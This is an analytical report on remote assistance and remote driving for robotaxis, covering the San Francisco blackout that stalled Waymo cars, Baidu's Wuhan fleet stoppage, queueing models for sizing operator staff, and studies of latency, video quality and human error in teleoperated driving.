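- **5:14 pm:** An ambulance sets out for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way. City staff phone Waymo at 5:28. At 5:55 they phone again to ask when its field team will arrive. The ambulance is 40 minutes late.
- **5:32 pm:** Firefighters leave for a fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit gets there in four minutes, but a Waymo blocks another. A dispatcher calls the hotline at 5:43 and is still on hold at 5:53.
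- **5:55 pm:** Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up its efforts to park cars or bring them back.
- **6:00 to 8:00 pm:** The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day.

Suspending service stopped new trips but did not clear the cars already stuck. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area, and they had 1,593 stoppage events in total. At most 829 cars stopped, so some must have stopped more than once. Many accounts, including a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), wrongly report more than 1,500 stalled cars.

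Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 cars according to SFCTA. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company knew of 62 retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks, and of two cars that first responders had moved.

The city's records measure the consequences better than the number of stops does. They contain 42 reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mention several cars. In seven reports, a stalled Waymo blocked a bus or tram, and one bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one call took 53 minutes. SFMTA considers the transit figure a serious undercount, because its staff were busy restoring service and made many reports only verbally.

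The event that stalled the cars also sent more fire engines and ambulances onto the same streets, which made the harm worse. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with a daily average of 507. An estimate that multiplies an average stall rate by an average emergency rate would miss this connection.

Waymo's account is more favourable. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It told the CPUC that the 1,593 stops do not measure its effect on traffic, because they include cars waiting in congestion or behind other vehicles. For the same reason, dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate.

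The two accounts are mostly compatible, since Waymo counted its cars' stops and successful crossings and the city counted obstructions. They differ on two points. Waymo reports no notable trouble in the early hours, yet a fire crew had to move one of its cars at about 2:20 pm. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city found at least four such incidents.

The published figures don't include how long each car was in the way. Waymo declined to say at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, according to SFCTA, and SFMTA has no access to the detailed reports that the company sent to the CPUC. If every car that drove on by itself had blocked a lane for two minutes, each of the 63 retrieved cars had blocked one for 40 minutes, and traffic was equally heavy everywhere, the delay formula would attribute about 94% of the total delay to the 63. These durations are invented, and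 some of the retrieved cars were already parked out of the way, but the example shows that "over 96% drove on" is compatible with serious harm.

Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they request confirmation less often. At the March hearing, the company said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave no numbers.

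These changes should help in the next blackout because they directly address what went wrong, but other events can still cause vehicles to get stuck. Small reports that on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars blocked intersections as more than 100,000 people tried to leave a fireworks show on the San Francisco waterfront, and that some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours.

### Which stops a remote driver could have ended

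Remote driving would have made little difference to most of the 1,593 stops. In over 96% of them the ADS eventually drove on, so it could still drive, and many of those cars were waiting for somebody to approve a crossing. Remote drivers would have come from the same limited staff, and driving a car across a dark junction takes longer than approving the crossing. Using them for these stops would probably have lengthened the backlog.

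Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

That leaves the 63 or so retrievals as a rough upper limit on what remote driving could have added, and the true number is probably lower. Some of those cars were out of traffic, so moving them did not clear the road. Others may have had a poor data link. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written soon after the outage, lists lost wireless communication as one possible cause, along with cars that rejected every suggestion and a poor system for sorting requests. centro.co.il's *Here's Why Waymo's Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage* (2025) reports that Waymo had not yet answered a journalist's question about whether slow mobile data had contributed.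 The link probably worked for most cars, since so many drove on, but a link good enough to deliver an approval may still be too slow for the live video that a remote driver needs.

Waymo's filing does not break the retrievals down by cause. The best evidence that remote driving would have helped comes from Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations. He said at the March hearing that firefighters cannot always reach Waymo by phone, and that when they do, its remote staff sometimes cannot move the car. Remote driving could help the staff move it, provided that the car can still move and the video is good enough, but it would not help firefighters reach Waymo.

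The delayed ambulance probably involved both difficulties. An available remote driver with a good link might have moved the obstructing car within a minute or two. A remote assistant might have done the same by suggesting a short move forward, if the ADS had accepted it. Instead, the city waited for a field team, which had still not arrived 27 minutes after the first call.

Smith also noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may need to move one particular car first, which is difficult if the remote system treats every car as a separate case. Driving that car remotely could free several cars, so the count of 63 retrievals could understate the benefit. Waymo would count the cars that drove off once the way was clear as having recovered by themselves.

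### The Wuhan stoppage

An entire fleet can lose its data link at once. This seems to have happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026 to Apollo Go, the Baidu robotaxi service whose remote drivers Smith had described a year earlier. About 80 to 100 cars stopped on ring roads and other main roads, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a retrospective on a Chinese news site. They caused heavy congestion, and several vehicles behind could not avoid hitting them. The AI Incident Database lists at least 100 cars, some of them on elevated roads.

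A lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the stoppage. 凤凰网 reports that the loss made the cars stop automatically where they were. Police announced only that a system failure was the likely cause and that nobody was injured. Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

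One passenger in a stuck car saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault. The passenger then got out through a door that still opened normally. Another passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Neither the SOS button nor the screen's phone function brought effective help, and traffic police got the passenger out.

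If the link did fail, neither remote driving nor remote advice could have helped that evening. An estimate of harm should treat such an event separately from everyday stops. It may happen only once in several years, but it stops many cars at once, wherever they are, and leaves only two protections. One is an ADS that can reach a safer place on its own before stopping, which a draft Chinese national standard would now require in effect. The other is a field team large enough for the whole fleet. If 100 cars are stuck and ten crews each need 20 minutes per car, including travel, the last car waits three hours and 20 minutes. The crews also have to drive through the congestion the cars have caused.

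A stoppage on this scale also harms the operator. Baidu suspended Apollo Go across Wuhan the next day, and the service stayed down for about four months. When cars returned in August, they served only outlying districts, and some users in one district still waited a long time without getting a car.

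## Working out how many remote staff are needed

Many of the cars that stalled in the San Francisco blackout were only waiting for a remote operator to answer. How quickly a stuck car gets moving depends on how soon an operator is free as well as on what the operator may do, since permission to drive the car remotely doesn't help until an operator is available.

### The load on an ordinary day

The request rate is the number of requests per hour that reach a person. Handling time is how long each one occupies that person. Multiplying them gives the load, which is the average number of people busy at any moment:

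load = requests per hour × handling time in hours

Suppose 3,000 vehicles are on the road, each makes one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds, or 1/120 of an hour, to handle. All three numbers are assumptions. The requests then create 3,000 × 1/120 = 25 hours of work each hour, which keeps 25 people busy.

A staff of exactly 25 would still fail. Requests arrive unevenly, and time that staff lose in a quiet minute does not come back in a busy one, so the queue would keep growing. Telephone call centres deal with this using the Erlang C formula, which gives the chance *P* that a request has to wait when *m* people share a load of *a*:

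*P* = *X* / (*S* + *X*)

Here *X* is (*a*ᵐ/*m*!) × *m*/(*m* − *a*), and *S* is the sum 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … up to *a*ᵐ⁻¹/(*m* − 1)!. The requests that do wait take, on average, the handling time divided by (*m* − *a*) to reach somebody. For a load of 25 and 30-second requests:

| Staff on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78% | 30 seconds |
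| 30 | 25% | 6 seconds |
| 35 | 4% | 3 seconds |
| 40 | 0.4% | 2 seconds |

In the larger fleet, ten people above the load are enough to make waiting rare. A smaller fleet needs proportionally more. With 300 cars the load is 2.5, but keeping the share of requests that wait below 4% takes seven people. That is one person per 43 cars, compared with one per 86 in the larger fleet. An operator-to-vehicle ratio that works for one company can therefore leave another with too few staff, even if their cars are equally capable.

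### Waymo's 70 assistants

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, according to its letter to Senator Markey. That is also about one assistant per 43 vehicles. Under the assumptions above, 70 assistants would each be busy 36% of the time, and almost no request would wait.

The real margin is unknown because Waymo keeps its request rate confidential, but its published figures give an upper limit on assistants' time per trip. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 705,600 minutes of work a week. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so assistants could spend at most about 1.8 minutes per trip, even with no idle time.

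The 70 people on duty are also not interchangeable, because each is certified only for certain tasks, and a specialised US team handles collisions, police and towing. Suppose 2% of the 3,000 hourly requests, or 60, each need a specialist for ten minutes, which makes a load of 10. If only ten of the 70 are specialists, their queue grows without limit while more than half of the other 60 people are idle. A buyer should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of request and each certified group, including remote drivers if the design has them.

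Each seat also needs several employees. Tesla told Markey that its operators typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift actively working. At five such shifts a week, filling 70 seats around the clock takes about 314 people, before allowing for holidays, sickness and training.

The February ratio is probably out of date. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October. With the same 70 assistants, each would cover 57 to 64 vehicles. That might be enough, since Waymo says requests per mile have fallen as its software improved. Outsiders can't check, because Waymo declined at the city's March hearing to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or to say when it would add capacity, according to SFCTA.

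### How long a request takes

Thirty seconds is a reasonable guess for how long simple advice takes. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml timed 18 people responding to requests based on six recorded road scenes, from accepting each request to submitting an answer. On average, classifying an obstacle as free space, a static object or a moving object took 28 seconds, drawing a path took 34, and placing waypoints took 36. The differences were not statistically significant.

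These times are probably too short because the participants worked from recordings, so no car ever rejected an answer or sent a second request. But the participants were also beginners, which probably made the times longer. They got faster over the session, though partly because the same six scenes were repeated.

The participants found the work fairly light. On a standard questionnaire scored from 1 to 21, average workload was 5.0 for classifying obstacles, 6.2 for waypoints and 6.9 for drawing paths. But each participant handled 18 requests in a session planned to last 45 to 50 minutes, including questionnaires, whereas on the assumed ordinary day each of 70 assistants would handle about 43 an hour for a whole shift.

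Some requests need far more than one answer from the operator. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes a simulation in which operators guided cars through 600 metres of motorway roadworks. At the default zoom, each car needed at least three inputs when the operator chose among suggested paths, at least seven when they placed waypoints, and at least ten when they drew the path.

The 23 participants, who had no experience of remote operation, received between one and four requests at once and had two minutes to resolve them all. When they had more requests at once, they missed more of them and left stopped cars unattended for longer. Their average workload, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two and 9.5 with four. They coped best with the extra requests when choosing a suggested path and worst when drawing paths.

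The researchers suggest that one to three requests at once may be suitable, and lean towards two because they reported the highest satisfaction there. That finding is doubtful, because lower scores meant greater satisfaction on their scale and two requests scored higher than one. Their participants were also young and fresh, and worked without network delay.

A remote assistant can handle several cars at once by setting a path for one and turning to another while the first one drives. A remote driver can't turn away while the car is moving. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) assigns each remote operator one vehicle at a time, and cites earlier work arguing that one person cannot both support a vehicle and oversee the fleet. That design therefore needs separate staff to watch the fleet.

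There is little good data on how much longer remote driving takes than remote advice. In early 2025, Tener and Lanir were still planning an experiment to compare the two. Part of the difference can be calculated. At Tesla's 10 mph cap, driving 200 metres takes 45 seconds, on top of the time the driver needs to understand the scene. Fleet logs would give better numbers. Waymo and Motional told Markey that they track how long staff take to handle requests, but neither published the results.

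### Goodall's estimates

Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, applied Erlang C to the extreme case where every vehicle in the United States drives itself and calls a remote operator when it needs one. He estimated that 25.3 million vehicles would be on the road in the busiest hour. Nobody had published how often such vehicles request help, so he used the rate at which test cars in California had switched out of automated mode instead. For Waymo in 2018, that was once every 397 hours.

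| Average time between requests | 1 minute each | 5 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,445,392 staff | 7,193,604 | 14,371,422 |
| 10 hours | 146,812 | 724,424 | 1,444,296 |
| 397 hours | 4,074 | 19,072 | 37,538 |

The figures cover the whole workforce, on two 12-hour shifts with four days on and four off. Though now historical, they show that the number of staff needed depends heavily on the request rate and far less on the standard of service. Goodall aimed to make an unanswered request no more likely than a pilot falling ill at the controls, yet tightening his target from one failure in a hundred hours to one in a billion added only 6.3% to the staff. The effect is this small for a national pool of operators but not for a small fleet.

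He also tested an emergency in which a million extra vehicles set off during the night shift's busiest hour. In that case, 57% of requests would have to wait, but only for about eight seconds on average. This looks reassuring because he assumes that cars still request help at their usual rate, but that rate jumps in a blackout.

In the most extreme case, every car needs a remote driver at once. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, considers a city where the authorities have made automated driving impossible, for example by jamming signals or closing roads on digital maps. In Boston, 147,000 vehicles would need remote drivers, but he had estimated only 19,072 operators for the entire country, and fewer than a third of those would be on shift at once.

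### When many cars request help together

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied what happens when requests arrive in batches. In the system they imagined, a car approaching an uncertain situation sends its data ahead, software simulates several ways the scene could develop, and a different person responds to each simulated scenario. A single car then occupies several people at once, so staffing must cover the size of the batch as well as the average load.

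Staff can handle even a large batch of requests if it happens only once. On the ordinary day, 70 staff can clear 140 requests a minute while 50 new ones arrive, so they would clear a sudden batch of 300 extra requests in about three minutes. A blackout is worse because a car that has just received help soon reaches another junction where the traffic lights are out and needs help again.

Erlang C breaks down here, since it would have the queue grow forever. In reality a waiting car makes no new requests, which limits the queue. The right model has a fixed number of cars that alternate between driving, waiting and getting help. Suppose 1,500 cars each need help after an average of ten minutes' driving, and 70 people take one minute per request:

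1. Together the staff can help 70 cars a minute. If nobody had to wait, the cars would make about 136 requests a minute, so a queue forms and the staff are never idle.
2. With 1,500 cars sharing 70 answers a minute, each car gets help once every 1,500 ÷ 70 = 21.4 minutes.
3. Those 21.4 minutes consist of ten minutes of driving, one minute of help and the wait. The average wait is therefore 21.4 − 10 − 1 = 10.4 minutes.

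If each case takes three minutes of remote driving, the staff can help 23.3 cars a minute. Each car then gets help once every 64.3 minutes, and the average wait is 64.3 − 10 − 3 = 51.3 minutes.

| | Advice, 1 minute | Remote driving, 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cars helped per hour | 4,200 | 1,400 |
| Average wait | 10 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Cars driving by themselves at any moment | 700 | 233 |

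For *N* cars, *m* staff, a handling time of *s* and an average drive of *d* between requests, the wait is *Ns*/*m* − *d* − *s*. If the result is negative, no lasting queue forms.

In the example, all 70 people handle requests from the affected city. If the other 1,500 cars in the fleet each keep making one ordinary request an hour, those requests occupy 12 or 13 people, and the average wait for advice in the blacked-out city rises to about 15 minutes.

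Remote driving can recover vehicles from more kinds of stop than remote advice can, but the same staff recover fewer vehicles per hour with it. The effect on waiting times depends on how often operators use remote driving. If 5% of the cases in the surge take three minutes of driving and the rest take one minute of advice, the average wait is about 12 minutes, instead of 10 with advice alone.

The comparison also assumes that the advice works. If each suggestion takes an assistant a minute and the ADS rejects so many that fewer than one in three succeeds, advice takes more than three minutes of staff time per recovered car, and remote driving becomes the quicker method. If the ADS will reject every path, further advice only delays help for other cars in the queue. A system that allows both methods should therefore limit the number of attempts at advice before the operator switches to driving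 or sends a field crew.

### Shortening the queue

Triage means answering the most urgent requests first. It shortens the wait for urgent requests and lengthens it for the others, and the average stays the same if all requests take equally long. In the advice example, a member of staff becomes free about every second. If 5% of requests are urgent and go straight to the front, they wait about a second, and the average wait for the others rises from 10.4 minutes to 11. The extra delay for the others is well justified when the urgent car is blocking an ambulance.

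That car can be hard to identify. Its sensors might detect the siren, but the information often comes from a dispatcher by phone. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the March hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, and that it was creating a triage system. Assigning a few staff only to the hotline would stop a backlog of routine confirmations from holding up the calls that identify urgent cars.

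Cutting the number of requests has a larger effect. If the cars in the example drove 20 minutes between requests instead of 10, the average wait would fall to under a minute. Waymo has introduced blackout marking to reduce requests, but it also means that more cars cross dark junctions without a human check.

Thirty reserve staff on duty would also reduce the average wait from 10.4 minutes to four, but keeping those 30 seats filled around the clock would take about 134 employees, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. Training people who already work nearby is cheaper. Aurora told Markey that it had cross-trained existing employees, including former vehicle operators, as remote assistance specialists. Such people count as a reserve only if they hold the right certification and can be at a desk within minutes.

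Removing vehicles from the road works even when no more staff are available. With 750 cars instead of 1,500, no lasting queue forms in the advice example. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers sessions to another centre.

Withdrawal has to start early because, in the example, more than 400 cars are already waiting ten minutes after the surge begins. In the blackout, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began. Its new alert should shorten that delay, provided someone on duty has the authority to stop the service without a long discussion.

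The number of requests also depends on how cars leave service. A car that drives back to its depot through the blackout may request help at each dark signal on the way, whereas one that parks at the nearest suitable place makes no more requests. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park first, and then brought them back to its depots in waves.

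## Why people make mistakes when they drive from a distance

A rescue can still go wrong when a remote driver is available. In the dead-end street, most people sitting in the car could steer it through the gap beside the lorry. A remote driver sees the gap slightly late and on flat screens, and cannot feel the wheels climb onto the verge. They may also have been helping a different car in another city a minute earlier.

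### How far the car travels during the delay

Three things take time before a remotely driven car responds to a hazard:

1. The picture travels from the car to the operator, who sees the road as it was a moment ago.
2. The operator notices the hazard and moves a hand or foot. A driver in the car needs this reaction time too.
3. The command travels back to the car.

Let *u* be the delay from car to operator, *d* the delay back, *r* the operator's reaction time and *v* the car's speed. The car travels *v* × (*u* + *r* + *d*) before it begins to respond to a hazard, whereas with a driver on board it travels only *v* × *r*. Remote driving therefore adds *v* × (*u* + *d*), the distance the car travels during the round-trip delay. The car then needs its normal braking distance to stop.

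| Speed | One-way delay of 0.15 s | Round trip of 0.3 s | Round trip of 0.5 s | Reaction time of 1 s (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.4 m | 0.9 m |
| 10 mph | 0.7 m | 1.3 m | 2.2 m | 4.5 m |
| 30 mph | 2.0 m | 4.0 m | 6.7 m | 13.4 m |

A speed cap limits only how far the remote car moves during the video delay. A cyclist at 15 mph still covers two metres in 0.3 seconds, so an operator who pulls out in front of one has two metres less room than the screen showed.

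The mobile network causes only part of the delay, because the camera, video compression and screen also take time. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites measurements from an open-source remote driving system in Munich, where the 4G network added a median of 36 ms compared with a wired link, but the total delay was 150 to 200 ms. In the paper's own simulator, a steering input took 413 ms to affect the screen image, even without added network delay.

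The car's steering can also be slow. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a test vehicle in which the network and the steering system together delayed steering commands by up to 750 ms. The researchers considered it safe below 20 km/h (about 12 mph). At that speed the car travels about four metres in 750 ms, so this limit seems high for steering through a narrow gap.

### The latencies disclosed in 2026

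Senator Markey asked the seven US companies for their average and worst-case latency. His office's report lists these one-way figures:

| Company | Average | Worst case, where listed |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | |
| Nuro | 200 ms | |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back | |
| Zoox | | 333 ms |
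| Aurora, Tesla | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Motional's round trip is therefore 380 ms. If Waymo's delay is the same in both directions, its round trip would be about 300 ms for US staff and 500 ms for staff abroad. It is unclear from the list whether the figures include the delay added by cameras and screens, so small differences between companies may not be meaningful.

Because Tesla gave no figure, the published latencies all belong to companies whose staff only advise.

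Markey's office warns that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. It cites a 2019 experiment by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues in which 300 ms was the delay in each direction, so the round trip took at least 600 ms. A company's latency can be compared directly with a research finding only if both figures are one-way delays or both are round-trip delays.

### How delay causes steering errors

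When the picture lags, a driver who turns the wheel and sees no response tends to turn it further. The car carries out both movements and swings too far. The driver's correction also arrives late, so the car weaves. Some operators avoid this by moving a little, stopping until the picture catches up, and moving again. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, call this stop-and-wait method inefficient. It works beside a parked lorry, but a car that keeps stopping is a hazard when it has to join moving traffic.

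Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios*, reprints the 2019 experiment. In a simulator, 28 people with driving licences drove a slalom between pylons, followed a winding road and parked between two cars. They did each task with no added delay, with 150 ms each way and with 300 ms each way. The simulator itself added another 67 ms. The slalom suffered most (the figures are medians):

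| Slalom | No added delay | 150 ms each way | 300 ms each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Largest steering angle | 24° | 28° | 35° |
| Share of time with a wheel out of the lane | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The wheels could not turn further than 35°, so with the longer delay the typical participant steered as far as the car allowed. On the winding road, the shorter delay made little difference to lane keeping, but the longer one made the car wander significantly more. Participants' workload scores, which covered all three tasks, rose from 4.5 with no added delay to 7.5 with the shorter delay and 13 with the longer one.

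Delay made no significant difference to parking, which participants did at an average of about 4 km/h. This suggests that a remote driver can cope with delay at walking pace. However, the published parking results cover speed, acceleration and steering angle but not how close participants came to the parked cars, and scraping one is the most likely mistake when parking.

Neumeier concluded that trained operators could probably manage a round-trip delay below 300 ms. His participants had never driven remotely, so practice might raise that limit. But the researchers warned that even delays that short could become dangerous with other traffic on the road.

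Musicant and colleagues had 29 students drive a simulated city route with pedestrians, traffic lights, overtaking and gaps in oncoming traffic, with a total delay of 50 or 150 ms. The longer delay made no significant difference to completion times, braking, steering or workload. A predictive display, which shows the car's estimated current position, did not help. In an earlier highway experiment by some of the same researchers, driving stayed stable at 150 ms and became significantly worse at 250 ms.

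Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested long delays, totaling about 500 and 700 ms, by adding 100 or 300 ms to the 413 ms already present in their simulator. Their 25 participants corrected their steering more often at the longer delay but did not drive significantly more slowly.

The studies are easier to compare by the total delay that the driver experienced:

| Experiment | Delay as the researchers describe it | Total delay | Main effect on driving |
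|---|---|---|---|
| Musicant and colleagues | 50 or 150 ms | 50 or 150 ms, plus any delay in the simulator | No significant difference |
| Neumeier | 150 ms each way | About 370 ms | Slower driving and sharper steering in the slalom |
| Neumeier | 300 ms each way | About 670 ms | Worse lane keeping in the slalom and on the winding road |
| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues | 100 or 300 ms added | About 500 or 700 ms | More steering corrections at the longer delay |

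These results suggest that steering starts to get worse somewhere between 150 and 400 ms of total delay, depending heavily on the task. Waymo's US round-trip delay of about 300 ms would fall within that range if anyone used the connection to drive remotely.

### Delay that keeps changing

Remote drivers can partly adapt to a constant delay by steering early by a fixed amount of time. If the delay keeps changing, the timing that worked at the last bend is wrong at the next. The video may also freeze and then jump. During a one-second freeze at 10 mph, the car moves 4.5 metres without the driver seeing it.

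*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, remote driving tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. Neumeier's experiment could not confirm this. On one extra track, the one-way delay varied between 0 and 250 ms from one road section to the next. Participants kept their lane worse there by one measure, but the delay may not have been the cause, because the road was different and they drove much faster. The test was also fairly mild, since the delay on a real link can change from one second to the next. Even so, 17 of the 28 participants named unpredictable delay as their main problem on that track.

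A buyer therefore learns little from an average latency. May Mobility's worst case is about four times its average. It would be more useful to know how often, and for how long, delays on the streets where its cars get stuck exceed the limit at which the company stops remote driving. Neumeier measured mobile networks while driving in Germany and found that remote driving was possible in principle, but that the networks varied too much for it to work reliably at all times.

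### What the screen leaves out

A driver in the car can lean forward, turn their head and look down at the kerb, but a remote driver sees only what the cameras cover. If the picture is too narrow, the remote driver may turn into a bollard beside the rear door or miss a cyclist coming up from behind. Several cameras widen the view, but the image can be distorted at the edges and where the pictures join, which is often where the nearest obstacle appears.

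Compression hides things that the cameras captured. Lu, Zhong and Shi write in *Teleoperation Technologies for Enhancing Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that high-resolution video normally needs at least 4 to 10 megabits per second, which is hard to sustain over cellular networks when the vehicle is moving. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite an average of 3 to 8 megabits per second for 4G. The system therefore has to discard detail, and small or low-contrast objects, such as a chain across an entrance, are the easiest to lose.

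Poor video often makes people react late. In a 2022 experiment that Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe, heavy compression significantly lengthened people's reaction times. Milder compression did not, although participants felt they were doing worse. Poor video therefore adds to the reaction time in the delay formula, as well as hiding some objects.

Video also makes distance hard to judge. An ordinary camera picture is flat, and an unusual camera height or lens can make a gap look wider or a wall look further away than it is. The driver then brakes late or tries a gap that is too small.

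Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026), in *Revisiting Direct Control*, tested a remedy on a real, car-sized vehicle. Their 18 participants, mostly students, drove it remotely around a 40-metre course with a parking space, a tight turn, an obstacle and a stop line. Each person drove once with camera pictures, once with an overhead view built from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and once with a front camera picture beside an overhead lidar view.

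The combined display led to faster laps and a lower workload than the other two, and participants found it easiest to use. Its advantage over cameras alone was only narrowly significant (p = 0.043, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). The cameras were also only 0.6 metres above the ground, because the designers had placed them for automated driving. Higher cameras might have narrowed the gap.

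An overhead view may prevent some errors and cause others. Kuczma and colleagues mention an earlier online study in which 150 people watched scenes without driving, and the overhead view sometimes made important features harder to notice. A remote driver may have to do two different tasks within a few seconds, such as judging the space beside a lorry and noticing a police officer's hand signal.

### No feel of the car

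A driver in the car feels braking through the seat and notices when a wheel touches the kerb. A remote driver usually gets no such feedback, so they may press the brake too lightly, see that the car is not slowing enough, and then press too hard. They may also keep driving after lightly hitting something because they did not feel it.

The best road evidence comes from *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025). It covers 14,292 km that 25 trainees drove remotely in Las Vegas for Vay, Hans's employer. The trainees drove in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph. A safety driver sat in each car and took over 183 times, about once every 78 km, because the remote driver had made a mistake.

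Typical mistakes were braking late for signs and reacting late to other road users. Most were minor. In the largest class, 104 of the 183 cases, other road users had to react but did not need an emergency manoeuvre, or the car committed a minor traffic violation. The researchers saw a significant chance of damage to the vehicle in only two cases.

Hans and Adamy also examined 2,644 km of driving by 20 remote drivers, some of it with nobody in the car. They counted 558 harsh braking events, or one every 4.7 km. When a driver braked late for a stop sign or red light, the car nearly always came to a sudden stop. In a survey of 19 drivers, 11 described braking as a challenge. Remote drivers can't feel braking and acceleration forces, so their screens display them instead.

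No comparison group drove the same streets from inside the car, so some of these mistakes may be ordinary bad driving. But the trainees' improvement with practice suggests that many came from driving remotely. All the trainees had at least two years of normal driving experience, yet safety drivers had to take over much less often as the trainees gained their first 400 km of remote experience. The improvement levelled off after 400 to 500 km.

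Operators get little practice from real rescues if their company uses remote driving only as a last resort. If each rescue covers 200 metres, an operator needs 2,000 rescues to drive 400 km. Almost all of the practice must therefore come from training, and operators who rarely drive remotely may need regular refreshers.

### Starting in an unfamiliar scene

A remote driver who connects after the car has stopped hasn't seen what happened beforehand, such as a child walking behind a parked van ten seconds earlier, which someone driving the car down the street would have seen. They must work out where the car is, which way it was going, what stopped it and who is nearby, often while other drivers are honking. If they start driving before they know this, they may move towards a person who is out of view or follow a lane marking that roadworks have replaced.

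Musicant and colleagues add that an operator who switches between vehicles has to adapt each time to a different interface, goal and traffic scene. A car that is 20 cm wider than the previous one has 10 cm less room on each side when it passes through a gap, and the operator cannot physically feel that difference.

The experiments mostly remove this difficulty. Kuczma and colleagues let participants practise on the course for as long as they wanted. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues put all the difficult scenes along one continuous drive, so participants were already at the wheel when each scene began. The Las Vegas trainees learned the local streets, knowledge that Hans and Adamy consider important for anticipating dangerous places and weak network coverage. A remote driver who rescues stuck cars in several cities has none of these advantages, so the published results probably understate the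 mistakes such a driver would make.

### Handing over control

Control passes between the automated driving system (ADS) and the remote driver at least twice in a rescue, and each handover can leave the car with no driver or with two. The remote driver may believe that the ADS will still brake for obstacles when the takeover has switched that function off. At the end of the rescue, they may let go of the controls before the ADS has accepted the task of driving. The steering may also jump at takeover if the remote driver's steering wheel points straight ahead while the car's wheels are turned.

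Handing over control while the car is stopped makes these mistakes less dangerous, because neither side has to act immediately. A display that clearly shows who is driving also helps, like the one in Tener and Lanir's prototype.

Mistakes can also happen when work is split between people. *The work organization in teleoperated driving* (Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler, 2024) describes a common division of labour in which a dispatcher watches the fleet and talks to people, while a remote operator helps individual cars. If the dispatcher learns by phone that a firefighter is standing behind a car and does not tell the operator, the operator may reverse towards the firefighter.

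### Fatigue and divided attention

Grabbe and colleagues say that operators have too little to do while they monitor vehicles and too much to do when they suddenly take over in a critical situation. A bored operator notices a hazard late, and an overloaded one may watch the front corner of the car and forget the rear. At 10 mph, a car travels 4.5 metres during one extra second of inattention, more than three times as far as it travels during a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds.

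The researchers lacked data on remote operators, so they used general estimates of human error from older reliability research. They put the chance of error at between 1% and 30% per intervention, whether the human guides a manoeuvre or chooses between paths. This range is too wide for predicting crashes, but it shows that people can make mistakes when giving advice, so an advisory design depends on the vehicle catching them.

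They also worked through an example of how human errors affect a whole service. In it, a vehicle needs help every 20 minutes, each problem takes five minutes to solve, and the operator fails once every 60 minutes. The average time between failures of the combined system is then 14 minutes, compared with 20 for the vehicle alone. The inputs are invented, but human errors shorten the time between failures whenever the service needs both the vehicle and the human to work.

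There is very little evidence on fatigue in remote driving. Experiments are short, partly out of consideration for participants. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cut their test from ten drives to five because the full version took up to three hours. A working shift is far longer, so these results cannot show how well someone drives near its end.

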